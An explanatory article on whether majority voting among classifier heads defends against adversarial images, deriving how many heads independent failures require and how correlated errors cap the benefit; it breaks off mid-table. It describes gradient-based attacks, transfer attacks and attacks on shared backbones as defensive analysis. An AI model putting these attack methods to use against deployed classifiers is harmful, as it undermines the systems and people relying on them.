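# Majority voting among classifier heads as a defence against adversarial examples, and how many heads are needed

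## Adversarial examples, classifier heads and the idea of voting

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning system gets it wrong. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a network that labels one photograph "panda" but mislabels a second photograph that a human can't tell apart from the first. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They constructed such an image for every sample they tried, on every network they studied.

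In one family of defences, several classifiers, or several output layers of one classifier, each pick a class, and the final prediction is the class that more than half of them pick. An attacker then has to fool more than half of the voters with a single altered image. The protection depends on the number of voters and on whether an alteration that fools one of them tends to fool the others too.

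### From pixels to a wrong answer

A classifier receives a digital image as a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small photographs, has images of 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers per image. Each image belongs to one of ten classes, such as cat, frog or truck. A neural network passes the numbers through a stack of layers, and the final layer produces ten scores, one per class. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the class with the highest probability is the prediction. During training, a loss measures how far off the prediction is. The usual loss is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability given to the correct class $y$. It is close to zero when $p_y$ is close to one and grows without limit as $p_y$ approaches zero.

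Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's parameters, which shows how to adjust each parameter to reduce the loss. The gradient with respect to the pixels can be computed in the same way. As the essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* explains, this gradient shows how to change each pixel to lower or raise the loss. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and changes the pixels to raise the loss.

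Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation of why very small changes to an input can fool a classifier. If a score is a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, with weights of average size $m$, an attacker can move every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, which raises the score by $\varepsilon m n$. With 3,072 inputs and $\varepsilon = 8/255$, the increase is about 96 times the average weight size, although no input has moved by more than about 3% of its range. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that real networks, though not weighted sums, behave linearly enough for the same method to work, and their attack takes one such step along the sign of the gradient.

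The standard attack today, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps:

1. Start from the original image plus a random change within the perturbation budget, the largest change the rules allow.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
3. Move each value by a fixed small step in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. Pull back any value that has strayed outside the budget, and return to step 2.

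In symbols, with step size $\alpha$ and with $\Pi$ for the pulling back,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y))\big).$$

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran this attack on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8 on the 0–255 brightness scale and steps of size 2. They used seven steps during training and twenty for their hardest test. Seven steps could change a value by as much as 14, so the pulling back is needed to keep it within the limit, and the attack has room to change direction on the way. Their defence was adversarial training: they attacked the network throughout its training and taught it the correct labels for the altered images.

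Researchers still use the budget of 8/255, as in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026). An attacker may change all 3,072 values at once, each by at most 8 brightness levels up or down. Researchers report robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. Any measured figure is an upper limit on the true one, because a better attack may exist. The usual test is AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) proposed it as the minimal test for any new defence.

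*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind the public leaderboard of the same name, reports an undefended network with 94.78% accuracy on clean images and 0.0% under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counts 98 defended models on the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 track, which allows perturbations of up to 8/255. Their mean robust accuracy is 53.44%, and the best reaches 75.28%, with 93.6% on clean images. The practical ceiling is probably below 100%. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimates, from a small study in which people viewed attacked images, that human accuracy peaks near 90% because about a tenth of the images no longer fit their original label.

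### Heads, backbones and separate models

A network can be divided into two parts. The backbone is the long stack of layers that turns pixels into features, a shorter list of numbers that summarises what is in the image. The head is the last layer, or last few layers, that turns features into class scores. The computation a defender needs to get five votes varies widely, depending on how much of the network the voters share.

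Five separate models, each with its own backbone, need five times as much computation and storage as one. Five heads on a shared backbone need barely more than a single network. The wide network of Mądry and colleagues ends in 640 features, so a one-layer head for ten classes needs 640 × 10 weights and 10 offsets, or 6,410 parameters. The networks that Bartoldson and colleagues trained for the same task had between 6 million and 316 million parameters. A defender could therefore add a hundred heads with little extra computation or storage.

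But all the heads use the same features, so an alteration that spoils the features affects every head. Szegedy and colleagues found a simple case of this at the start of research on adversarial examples. They trained a small car detector on the last-layer features of an unchanged network with about a billion parameters. Barely visible changes to pictures of cars made the detector miss the cars.

Heads can also be attached at different depths of one network, so that they use early, middle and late features. The image still needs only one pass through the backbone. However, early features are cruder, and a head that uses them may need several layers of its own to vote usefully. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2026) uses a similar layout to detect malicious instructions hidden in the material a model processes. In that system, the combined decision changes only if a single perturbation of the network's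 internal features flips the decision at a set number of layers simultaneously.

### Four ways to combine the answers

Majority voting outputs the class that more than half of the heads choose, and gives no answer if there is no such class. Plurality voting outputs the class with the most votes, even if that is far fewer than half. Score averaging averages the heads' scores for each class and outputs the class with the highest average. Unanimity with rejection gives an answer only when all heads agree. Authors do not always use these names consistently. For example, *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models* (Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) gives a formula for a "majority vote" that is a plurality vote, with ties broken arbitrarily.

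Suppose an image shows a cat, and five heads spread their probability over four classes as follows.

| Head | Cat | Dog | Deer | Frog | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.10 | cat |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.15 | cat |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.25 | cat |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | dog |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.10 | deer |
| Average | 0.272 | 0.464 | 0.142 | 0.122 | |

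Majority and plurality voting both give "cat", with three votes. Averaging gives "dog", because head 4 assigns it a very high probability and every other head ranks it second. Unanimity gives no answer. If the attacker shifts head 3's output to 0.40 for frog and 0.25 for cat, cat has two votes left, and dog, deer and frog have one each. Majority voting then gives no answer, while the other three rules give the same results as before.

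The rules also differ in how many heads an attacker must change. In the table, only three heads were right at first, so changing one of them removed the majority. When all five are right, an attack must change at least three to remove the majority, and at least three must agree on the same wrong class to produce a wrong answer rather than none. *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026), which puts a yes-or-no decision to five heads, states the converse, that if three heads keep their original majority vote, the decision stands whatever the other two do. Plurality is never easier to overturn than majority, since a class with more than half of the votes also has the most. Unanimity makes wrong answers hardest to obtain, because all five heads must make the same mistake. But changing one vote is enough to force a refusal, and heads that disagree about an unaltered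 image also cause one.

Averaging can let one head outweigh the others when a system adds up raw scores, as many do, because raw scores have no cap. When the heads report probabilities, no head can contribute more than a fifth of the total. Devvrit and colleagues summed the scores of three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, and the ensemble had a robust accuracy of only 51.9%. On the images that the attack had built against the sum, two of the models were still right 65.5% and 66.8% of the time, but the third managed only 48.8%, and its large scores pulled the total towards the wrong class. The same three models reached 57.4% when they voted, under the strongest attack the researchers could devise against a vote. The 51.9% and 57.4% figures come from different attacks, and the vote is harder to test properly because a vote count changes in whole steps and has no gradient to follow.

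### Why a vote might help, and what threatens it

With majority voting, an attack must fool more than half of the heads to succeed, such as three out of five or 51 out of 101. All heads receive the same image, so the attacker must do this with a single set of small pixel changes, and the limit on their size doesn't increase with the number of heads. If changes that fool one head are not especially effective against the others, each additional head makes the attack harder.

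How well a vote works as a defence depends largely on what the attacker knows. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines a "white-box" attacker as one who has the complete model with all its parameters, and can therefore compute any gradient. A black-box attacker cannot inspect the model, but may be able to submit images and read the answers, or may know the training data. An adaptive attacker designs the attack around the specific defence. Against a vote, such an attacker could concentrate on the three heads that are easiest to fool.

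Carlini and colleagues think tests without adaptive attacks are of very limited use. They borrow a principle from cryptography, that a defender may keep a replaceable key secret but must assume that everyone knows the method. A defence that fails this standard may only be spoiling the gradients that off-the-shelf attacks rely on, a fault known as gradient masking.

An attacker who cannot see the heads can still train a substitute network, build adversarial examples against it, and send them to the real target. This works to the extent that adversarial examples transfer from one model to another. Szegedy and colleagues measured transfer on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Images they built against one small network fooled a network of a different size 20.3% of the time, compared with 6.6% in the opposite direction. Random noise of larger average size fooled neither network. They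 also found transfer between networks trained on separate halves of the data.

Goodfellow and colleagues traced transfer to the near-linear behaviour described above. Networks trained on the same task end up with similar weights, and a perturbation only has to point roughly in a direction that increases another network's loss to harm it. The researchers also measured how often fooled classifiers agree on the wrong class, which matters for voting because a wrong class can win a majority only if enough voters choose it. When a deep network and a much simpler classifier both misclassified an altered digit, the simpler one picked the same wrong class 84.6% of the time.

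They also tested an ensemble of twelve networks trained on MNIST that differed only in their random seeds. Images built to fool all twelve raised the ensemble's error rate to 91.1%, and images built to fool just one raised it to 87.9%. Their hypothesis concerned averaging rather than voting, and the attack could change each pixel by a large amount, up to a quarter of the pixel range. Even so, it is hard to see how an attack on one network could raise the ensemble's error that far unless most of the other eleven also failed.

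Adversarial training weakens transfer but does not remove it. The defended CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 87.3% on clean images and 50.0% under a direct seven-step attack. It scored 64.2% on images made by running the same attack on a separately trained copy. The transferred attack therefore caused roughly three fifths of the drop in accuracy that the direct attack did.

Some evidence points the other way. *Do Deep Minds Think Alike?* (2020) tested four classifiers with the same architecture and training data. For each of 25 images, it found attacks that fooled each of the 15 possible subsets of the four while leaving the others correct. So even near-identical classifiers have separate weaknesses, and transfer is not automatic, as a defender would hope. But the attacker in that experiment chose which classifiers to fool, and an attacker who can fool any subset can fool a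 majority and so defeat the vote.

Theory papers often start from conditions that favour voting. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) treats the failures of sufficiently diverse models as largely independent. It then uses a tail bound, an upper limit on the probability that at least half of the voters fail together, to show that the risk falls exponentially as voters are added. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives two conditions under which a vote is reliable: either a fixed majority of the models withstands the attack on that input, or the models err independently and each is right more than half of the time. A defender who will tolerate one wrong majority in a thousand attacks therefore needs to know how many heads that takes, given the probability that each one is fooled. The defender also needs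 to know whether any real set of heads, facing an attacker who chooses the image, errs independently enough for that number to be meaningful.

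## How many heads are needed if they fail independently

Suppose an attack alters an image by some fixed procedure, and each of $k$ heads then mislabels the image with probability $p$, the per-head fooling rate. Suppose also that the heads fail independently, so knowing which heads are wrong gives no information about the rest. The number of wrong heads then follows a binomial distribution with parameters $k$ and $p$. With $k$ odd, the correct class loses its majority when at least $(k+1)/2$ heads are wrong.

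### The exact probability

Take three heads, each wrong 30% of the time. Any particular pair of heads fails while the remaining head survives with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063, and there are three such pairs, which makes 0.189. All three fail together with probability 0.027. The vote therefore fails with probability 0.216. The general formula adds up such terms:

$$P_k=\sum_{j=(k+1)/2}^{k}\binom{k}{j}\,p^{j}(1-p)^{k-j},$$

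where $\binom{k}{j}$ is the number of ways to choose which $j$ heads fail.

A single head fails 30% of the time, and adding two more removes only a little over a quarter of those failures. The probability of a wrong majority falls to 0.163 with five heads, 0.078 with eleven and 0.026 with twenty-one. A defender who accepts one wrong majority in a thousand attacks needs 55 heads.

### Two bounds that can be solved for k

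To find $k$ from the exact sum, we have to evaluate it for one value of $k$ after another. A tail bound is simpler and can be solved for $k$ directly. Any $k$ that brings the bound down to the target failure rate $\tau$ is large enough, though it may be larger than necessary.

Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, is the easiest to use. For $k$ independent quantities that each equal 0 or 1, it limits the probability that their sum exceeds its average by $t$ or more to $e^{-2t^2/k}$. On average $kp$ heads are wrong, and the vote fails at $k/2$, so $t = k(\tfrac12 - p)$ and

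$$P_k \le e^{-2k(1/2-p)^2}.$$

The Chernoff bound is tighter. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* applies it to a majority vote under attack in Theorem C.6. Let $Z_i$ equal 1 if head $i$ mislabels the altered image and 0 otherwise, let $p_i$ be the probability that $Z_i = 1$, and let $S$ be the number of wrong heads. The theorem assumes that every $p_i$ is at most some $p < 1/2$. The proof follows.

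1. Choose any $t > 0$. The event $S \ge k/2$ is the same as the event $e^{tS} \ge e^{tk/2}$. A positive quantity reaches a given level with a probability of at most its average divided by that level, so $P_k \le \mathbb{E}[e^{tS}]\,e^{-tk/2}$.
2. Because the heads fail independently, the average of the product $e^{tZ_1}e^{tZ_2}\cdots e^{tZ_k}$ equals the product of the averages. Each factor equals $e^t$ with probability $p_i$ and 1 otherwise, so its average is $1 - p_i + p_i e^t$, which is at most $1 - p + pe^t$.
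3. Hence $P_k \le \big[(1-p+pe^t)\,e^{-t/2}\big]^k$ for every positive $t$.
4. The expression in brackets is smallest when $e^t = (1-p)/p$. This value of $t$ is positive because $p$ is below one half.
5. With that choice, $1-p+pe^t$ becomes $2(1-p)$ and $e^{-t/2}$ becomes $\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. Their product is $2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$.

The result is

$$P_k \le \big(2\sqrt{p(1-p)}\big)^k = e^{-kD}, \qquad D = -\ln\!\big(2\sqrt{p(1-p)}\big).$$

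$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, here a fair coin and a coin with bias $p$. It is zero at $p = \tfrac12$ and grows as $p$ falls. At $p = 0.3$, each additional head multiplies the bound by 0.917. The proof uses independence only at step 2, to split the product, but without it the proof doesn't establish the exponential decline.

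Setting $e^{-kD}$ equal to $\tau$ and solving gives the head count:

$$k \ge \frac{\ln(1/\tau)}{D}.$$

Hoeffding's bound gives the same formula with $2(\tfrac12-p)^2$ in place of $D$. In terms of the gap $g = \tfrac12 - p$, $D = 2g^2 + 4g^4 + \dots$, and all later terms are positive, so Chernoff's bound never requires more heads than Hoeffding's. When the gap is small, the two bounds give nearly the same number of heads.

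### Head counts for one failure in a million

When $\tau$ is one in a million, $\ln(1/\tau)$ is 13.8. The table rounds each answer up to the next odd number. The last column gives the smallest odd $k$ for which the exact sum is at most $\tau$.

| Per-head fooling rate $p$ | Hoeffding | Chernoff | Exact binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 45 | 29 | 23 |
| 0.20 | 77 | 63 | 51 |
| 0.30 | 173 | 159 | 131 |
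| 0.40 | 691 | 677 | 553 |
| 0.45 | 2,765 | 2,751 | 2,249 |

Even the Chernoff bound overstates the number of heads needed by about a fifth over most of the table. At $p = 0.3$ it gives 159 heads, but the exact failure probability with that many is about 0.07 in a million, roughly fifteen times below the target. The bound has the right exponential rate but omits a factor that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{k}$. It is close to useless for small votes. For five heads at $p = 0.3$, it gives 0.65 when the true failure probability is 0.163.

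A stricter target requires relatively few extra heads. Each added head multiplies the bound by the same factor, so each tenfold cut in $\tau$ requires the same number of extra heads, about 26 at $p = 0.3$. The Chernoff count is 81 heads for one failure in a thousand, 159 for one in a million, and 239 for one in a billion.

The fooling rate matters far more. When $p$ goes from 0.3 to 0.4 and then to 0.45, the gap $g$ to one half halves each time and the head count roughly quadruples. The average number of wrong heads is $kg$ below the $k/2$ that would lose the vote, a distance proportional to $k$. The standard deviation of that number, $\sqrt{kp(1-p)}$, grows only with $\sqrt{k}$, so the safety margin in standard deviations is proportional to $g\sqrt{k}$. A one-in-a-million failure rate requires a margin of about five standard deviations, so a defender with half the gap needs four times as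 many heads to reach it.

The logarithm in the formula depends on full independence. *The More the Worst-Case-Merrier*, by Karge and Rudolph, first derives a voter count from Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the average and variance of a sum, and then a better one from Hoeffding's. In one example, with 101 alternatives and a required success rate of 99%, the count drops from 80,000 to 80. For heads with $p = 0.3$ and a one-in-a-million target, Chebyshev's inequality gives 5.25 million heads, while Chernoff's gives 159. But Chebyshev's figure holds even if the heads are only pairwise uncorrelated.

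On a shared backbone, 159 one-layer heads of the size given earlier have about a million parameters in total, and 2,751 have under 18 million. However, heads that share features are the least likely to fail independently.

### When the attack fools more than half of the heads

The calculation dates back to the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 as an argument for majority decisions in society. Karge and Rudolph state it for an odd number of independent voters who choose between two alternatives and are each right with the same probability, above one half. The probability of a correct majority then rises as the group grows and approaches certainty. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* uses the theorem to justify committees of language models that judge other models' answers.

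Adding two heads to a vote shows where the condition comes from. The two newcomers can change the outcome only if the existing heads were split by a single vote. They turn a right answer into a wrong one if the right side led by one and both newcomers are wrong, and they rescue a wrong answer if the wrong side led by one and both are right. With independent heads, the difference between these probabilities is

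$$P_{k+2}-P_k=\binom{k}{(k+1)/2}\,[p(1-p)]^{(k+1)/2}\,(2p-1).$$

Every factor on the right is positive except possibly the last. Each extra pair of heads therefore lowers the failure rate if $p$ is below one half, leaves it unchanged if $p$ is exactly one half, and raises it if $p$ is above one half. At $p = 0.6$, a single head fails 60% of the time, while a majority vote fails 65% of the time with three heads, 68% with five and 98% with 101.

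*Selecting a number of voters for a voting ensemble* (Bax, 2021) applies the same two-voter argument to a fixed pool of classifiers from which a random subset votes on each input. If 51 of 101 classifiers are wrong on an input, a classifier picked at random is wrong 50.5% of the time, but the vote of all 101 is always wrong. More voters therefore help on inputs where fewer than half of the pool is wrong and hurt on the others, including those where an attack fools most of the heads.

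Attacks fooled one of the judge models in the thesis 73.8% of the time. Seven independent judges with that rate would return a wrong majority in 92% of attacks, but the measured rate for a committee of seven different models was 19.3%. Because the weak judge does not meet Condorcet's condition, the thesis attributes the committee's lower rate to the variety of its members.

Steady improvement also requires equally accurate heads. Karge and Rudolph prove that when individual accuracies vary, a larger group can do worse than a smaller one with the same average accuracy, however large the groups are. Suppose that an attack always fools 30 of 101 heads and never fools the rest. The average fooling rate is just under 0.3, and the vote never fails. A larger set of heads, each fooled at that average rate, would sometimes fail. A defender who knows only the average can still use Hoeffding's bound,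 which holds for heads with unequal fooling rates when the average replaces $p$.

### What p has to measure

For each head, $p$ is the probability that the head mislabels the one altered image that all of them receive. This is usually much lower than the success rate of an attack aimed at that head. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* notes that projected gradient descent can make an undefended network misclassify every image in a test set. Putting that success rate into the formula would give $p = 1$ and wrongly imply that voting is hopeless, because the rate only shows that each head can be fooled by an attack designed for it.

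The defended network of Mądry and colleagues had an error rate of 50.0% under the direct attack and 35.8% under the transferred one. At 50.0%, no number of heads is enough. If every head were fooled 35.8% of the time and the heads failed independently, 329 heads would bring the vote's failure rate below one in a million.

Real attacks often fool some heads more reliably than others, because the attacker has to build the image against some model. Suppose the attacker aims at one of the voting heads and fools it every time, while each of the others is fooled with probability $p = 0.3$. With three heads, the vote fails if at least one of the other two is fooled, which happens 51% of the time. Five heads reduce this to 35%, eleven to 15% and twenty-one to about 5%, because the target's lost vote matters less as heads are added. The vote would fail more often if the attacker aimed at many heads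 at once and raised $p$ for all of them.

To measure $p$, a defender can fix the attack procedure, generate one altered image for each test image, show it to every head and record each head's error rate. The errors should include those a head would make without an attack, because every wrong label counts as an error in Theorem C.6. For example, the three adversarially trained models of Devvrit and colleagues were wrong on 34.5%, 33.2% and 51.2% of images built against their summed scores. If those errors were independent, a majority of the three would be wrong on 34.4% of the images. That is slightly worse than the best model alone, because one of the three is wrong more than half the time.

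The estimate of $p$ also has to be precise. If $p$ is measured as 0.30 on 1,000 test images, the true rate could easily be 0.33, which would raise the number of heads the Chernoff bound requires from 159 to 225. A true rate of 0.35 would raise it to 293.

### More than two classes

Wrong heads must all agree when there are two classes, but with ten their votes may scatter over nine wrong classes, and the result then depends on the voting rule. Under majority voting, $P_k$ is still the probability that the correct class fails to get a majority. In some of these cases no class gets a majority and the vote gives no answer, so $P_k$ is an upper limit on the probability of a wrong answer.

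Plurality voting gains more from scattered errors, since the correct class only has to beat each wrong class separately. List and Goodin extended Condorcet's theorem to this rule in 2001. Voters need only be more likely to choose the correct alternative than any particular wrong one, and the probability of a correct outcome then approaches one as the group grows. Karge and Rudolph turn this into a number. If the correct class has an average vote share at least $\Delta$ above that of every wrong class, and there are $m$ classes, it is enough to have

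$$k \ge \frac{2}{\Delta^2}\,\ln\frac{2(m-1)}{\tau}.$$

Suppose the attack fools each head 60% of the time and the wrong votes spread evenly over nine classes. The correct class then gets 40% of the votes on average and each wrong class gets 6.7%, so $\Delta$ is one third. With 301 independent heads, plurality voting fails in fewer than one in a million attacks, although majority voting would almost never choose the correct class.

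An attacker benefits if the fooled heads agree on a wrong class instead of scattering their votes. If a fraction $a$ of the fooled heads choose the same wrong class, the correct class stays ahead on average only while $p < 1/(1+a)$. The limit is 0.9 if the fooled heads spread evenly over nine wrong classes, and 0.5 if they all agree. The two digit classifiers of Goodfellow and colleagues agreed at a rate of 84.6%. Using that rate for $a$ gives a limit of 0.54, so plurality voting would have little advantage left, and a cautious defender should plan with the two-class formula.

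### Independence through secret randomness

Shi, Hsu and Bishop (2019), in *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning*, design the voters to be independent and then apply Hoeffding's inequality much as above. Their defence trains $M$ networks. For each network, secret coin tosses, one per class, split the classes into two groups, and the network learns to tell which group an image belongs to. Each class thus has a codeword, the string of its $M$ group labels. The system outputs the class whose codeword best matches the networks' $M$ answers, but abstains if a fraction $r$ or more of the answers disagree with that codeword.

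An attacker who wants a picture of a cat labelled "frog" has to make nearly all of the answers match the frog codeword. About half of the networks have cats and frogs in the same group and need no change. Each of the others must flip, and the perturbation fails to flip it with probability at least $\delta$. Any given answer therefore matches the frog codeword with probability at most $1 - \delta/2$. The attacker can afford fewer than $Mr$ mismatches but should expect at least $M\delta/2$. If $r$ is below $\delta/2$, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of success to

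$$e^{-2M(\delta/2-r)^2}.$$

With $\delta = 0.5$ and $r = 0.1$, for example, 308 networks keep the attacker's success rate for one target class below one in a million. The failures are independent because each network has its own coin tosses, and the attacker has to fix the perturbation without knowing them. The proof covers an attacker who submits a batch of images and sees the system's answers, but not one who chooses later images based on earlier answers.

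The coin tosses cannot guarantee a favourable $\delta$. Shi and colleagues trained 40 such networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with images built against an ordinary ten-class network, using perturbations of up to 8 brightness levels. For most pairs of classes, enough networks resisted. But many images were vulnerable when the target was "frog", apparently because the networks learned to detect frogs whichever group the frogs were in. When a perturbation flips nearly every network, $\delta$ is close to zero and adding networks does not help, even though their failures are independent. The threshold $r$ must still exceed the networks' ordinary error rate, or the system will abstain on too many unaltered images. Shi and colleagues therefore regard their method as incompatible with standard robust training, which would force them to choose a larger $r$.

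### What the calculation assumes

The head counts in the table hold under the following conditions:

- **One fixed attack procedure.** The procedure may be random and may even use knowledge of the heads, but $p$ and the independence of the failures must hold for that procedure. A better attack means a new $p$.
- **A fooling rate below one half.** Theorem C.6 requires this of every head. By Hoeffding's bound, it is enough if the average is below one half.
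- **An odd number of equal votes.** No head counts for more than another, and ties cannot occur.
- **Randomly drawn images.** The failure rate is an average over images from the same source as the test set. It gives no assurance about any particular image.
- **Full independence.** Every combination of failures must be as likely as the product of the separate probabilities. It is not enough that pairs of heads are uncorrelated.

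The usual test sets are too small to confirm a failure rate of one in a million. If a defender attacks 10,000 images and sees no wrong majority, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. Any claim of a lower rate depends on the assumption that the heads fail independently.

Bax calculates the highest error rate a majority vote can have when the heads do not fail independently. Three classifiers that are each wrong 10% of the time can produce a wrong majority 15% of the time, if each of the three pairs fails together on a separate 5% of inputs. For $k$ heads that are each wrong with probability $p$, the worst case is $2p\,(1 - \tfrac{1}{k+1})$. It occurs when heads fail only in groups just large enough to form a majority, because this spreads their errors over the most wrong votes. For 159 heads with $p = 0.3$, the worst case is 59.6%, compared with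 less than one in a million under independence.

The individual fooling rates are the same in both cases, so a defender also needs data on how the heads' answers are related. *How many classifiers do we need?* (2024) recommends measuring disagreement, the degree to which classifiers give different answers on a dataset. Disagreement is easy to compute and correlates strongly and linearly with majority-vote accuracy, but the exact relationship is not clear in advance.

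## What happens to the bound when heads share errors

When heads share a backbone, an attacker can ignore the heads and alter the image until the backbone computes misleading features. In the extreme case, an altered photograph of a cat produces exactly the same features as some photograph of a frog. Every head that labels the frog correctly also labels the cat "frog", so adding heads does not help.

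### Attacks on the shared features

Real attacks come close to this. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) attacked DINOv2, a public backbone that many developers build on. They ran 50 steps of projected gradient descent to make the altered image's features less similar to the original features, instead of targeting a classifier's loss. The attack used no information about any head, and it typically changed a pixel value by about 2.5 brightness levels out of 255.

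They then passed the altered images to two heads on the small version of DINOv2. The accuracy of the classification head, which names the object in the picture, fell from 96.3% to 0.1%. The score of the segmentation head, which marks which pixels belong to which object, fell from 81.4 to 11.6. For comparison, an attack aimed directly at the classification head reduced its accuracy to 0.0%. An attack aimed at the segmentation head reduced the classification head's accuracy only to 40.6%, so heads with different tasks can fail separately if the attacker targets only one of them. Voting heads all have the same task, which probably makes their failures more alike.

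*With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) describes a similar attack that requires knowing only which public backbone a system uses. Keeping the heads secret is therefore not enough to protect the vote.

Changing the backbone helps much more. Pulfer and colleagues retrained all of DINOv2's parameters on a classification task, then tested it with images built against the original. The retrained model classified 92.4% of them correctly, compared with 0.2% for the unchanged backbone. A lighter method of retraining, which adds a small number of new parameters, reached only 10.4%. *Backbone is All You Need* (2026) reports a similar contrast for detectors of AI-generated images. Several variants of its attack succeeded at least 98% of the time against a detector on the attacked backbone. Images built against DINOv2 fooled detectors on two other backbones 31% and 28%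 of the time. Separate backbones therefore reduce shared errors, but at rates near 30%, many images could still fool several models at once.

### A bound that allows for correlation

The error correlation $\rho$ measures how strongly two heads' failures go together. If the attack fools each of two heads with probability $p$, and fools both with probability $p_{12}$, then

$$\rho = \frac{p_{12}-p^2}{p(1-p)}.$$

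When $p = 0.3$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the attack fools both heads with probability 0.111 instead of 0.09. If one head is wrong, the other is wrong with probability 0.37 instead of 0.3. A defender could easily overlook such a mild dependence.

Theorem C.7 of *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* replaces the independence assumption of Theorem C.6 with a limit on correlation. Every head is still wrong with probability at most $p < 1/2$, and no two heads' errors have a correlation above $\rho$. The probability of a wrong majority among $k$ heads then satisfies

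$$P_k \le \frac{V}{V+k(\tfrac12-p)^2}, \qquad V = p(1-p)\,[1+(k-1)\rho].$$

The proof uses Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided version of Chebyshev's. For any $t > 0$, a random quantity with variance $\sigma^2$ exceeds its average by $t$ or more with probability at most $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+t^2)$. To see why, let $Y$ be the quantity minus its average, and pick any $u \ge 0$. If $Y \ge t$, then $(Y+u)^2 \ge (t+u)^2$. The average of $(Y+u)^2$ is $\sigma^2+u^2$, so the probability that $Y \ge t$ is at most $(\sigma^2+u^2)/(t+u)^2$. Setting $u = \sigma^2/t$ minimizes this bound and gives the inequality.

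The theorem follows in four steps:

1. Define $Z_i$ and the number of wrong heads $S$ as in the proof of Theorem C.6. The variance of each $Z_i$ is at most $p(1-p)$.
2. The variance of $S$ is the sum of the $k$ variances and the $k(k-1)$ covariances, each of which is at most $\rho\,p(1-p)$. It is therefore at most $kp(1-p)[1+(k-1)\rho] = kV$.
3. The average of $S$ is at most $kp$, so a wrong majority requires $S$ to exceed its average by at least $k(\tfrac12-p)$.
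4. Cantelli's inequality gives $P_k \le kV/\big(kV+k^2(\tfrac12-p)^2\big)$. Dividing top and bottom by $k$ gives the theorem.

The proof uses only the variance of $S$, so it doesn't matter which heads fail together. Negative correlations would reduce the variance and make the vote safer.

### Why more heads stop helping

As $k$ grows, both $V$ and $k(\tfrac12-p)^2$ grow in proportion to $k$. The bound therefore approaches a fixed level:

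$$\frac{\rho\,p(1-p)}{\rho\,p(1-p)+(\tfrac12-p)^2}.$$

The table gives this level for several fooling rates and correlations.

| Per-head fooling rate $p$ | $\rho = 0.001$ | $\rho = 0.01$ | $\rho = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.06% | 0.56% | 5.3% |
| 0.2 | 0.18% | 1.7% | 15% |
| 0.3 | 0.52% | 5.0% | 34% |
| 0.4 | 2.3% | 19% | 71% |

With $p = 0.3$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the bound for the 159 heads that were enough under independence is 36%, and adding more heads cannot bring it below 34%. Getting the bound down to one in a million, even with unlimited heads, would require a correlation below about 0.0000002, which no ordinary test could confirm. If a defender compares two heads on 10,000 attacked images, the measured correlation has a standard error of about 0.01, and a true correlation of 0.01 is enough to keep the bound from falling below about 5%.

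The effective number of heads gives another view of the same limit:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

This is the number of uncorrelated heads whose share of wrong votes would have the same variance. It never exceeds $1/\rho$. With $\rho = 0.1$, 5 heads are equivalent to 3.6 uncorrelated ones, 21 to 7, 101 to 9.2, and a million to just under 10. Since $1/\rho$ does not depend on $p$, making each head more accurate does not raise this limit, although it lowers the failure rate.

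Putting $k_{\text{eff}}$ into the binomial formula does not give a reliable failure probability, because two distributions with the same variance can have very different probabilities of an extreme result.

### An attack that sometimes ruins the features

A small model shows how far the bound can be from the truth. Suppose that, with probability 0.02, the attack ruins the backbone's features and fools every head. Otherwise, it fools each head independently with probability 0.1. The fooling rate of each head is

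$$p = 0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.1 = 0.118.$$

The attack fools two given heads together with probability $0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.01 = 0.0298$. This makes the correlation $(0.0298-0.0139)/0.1041$, or about 0.15.

| Heads | If failures were independent | True failure rate | Theorem C.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
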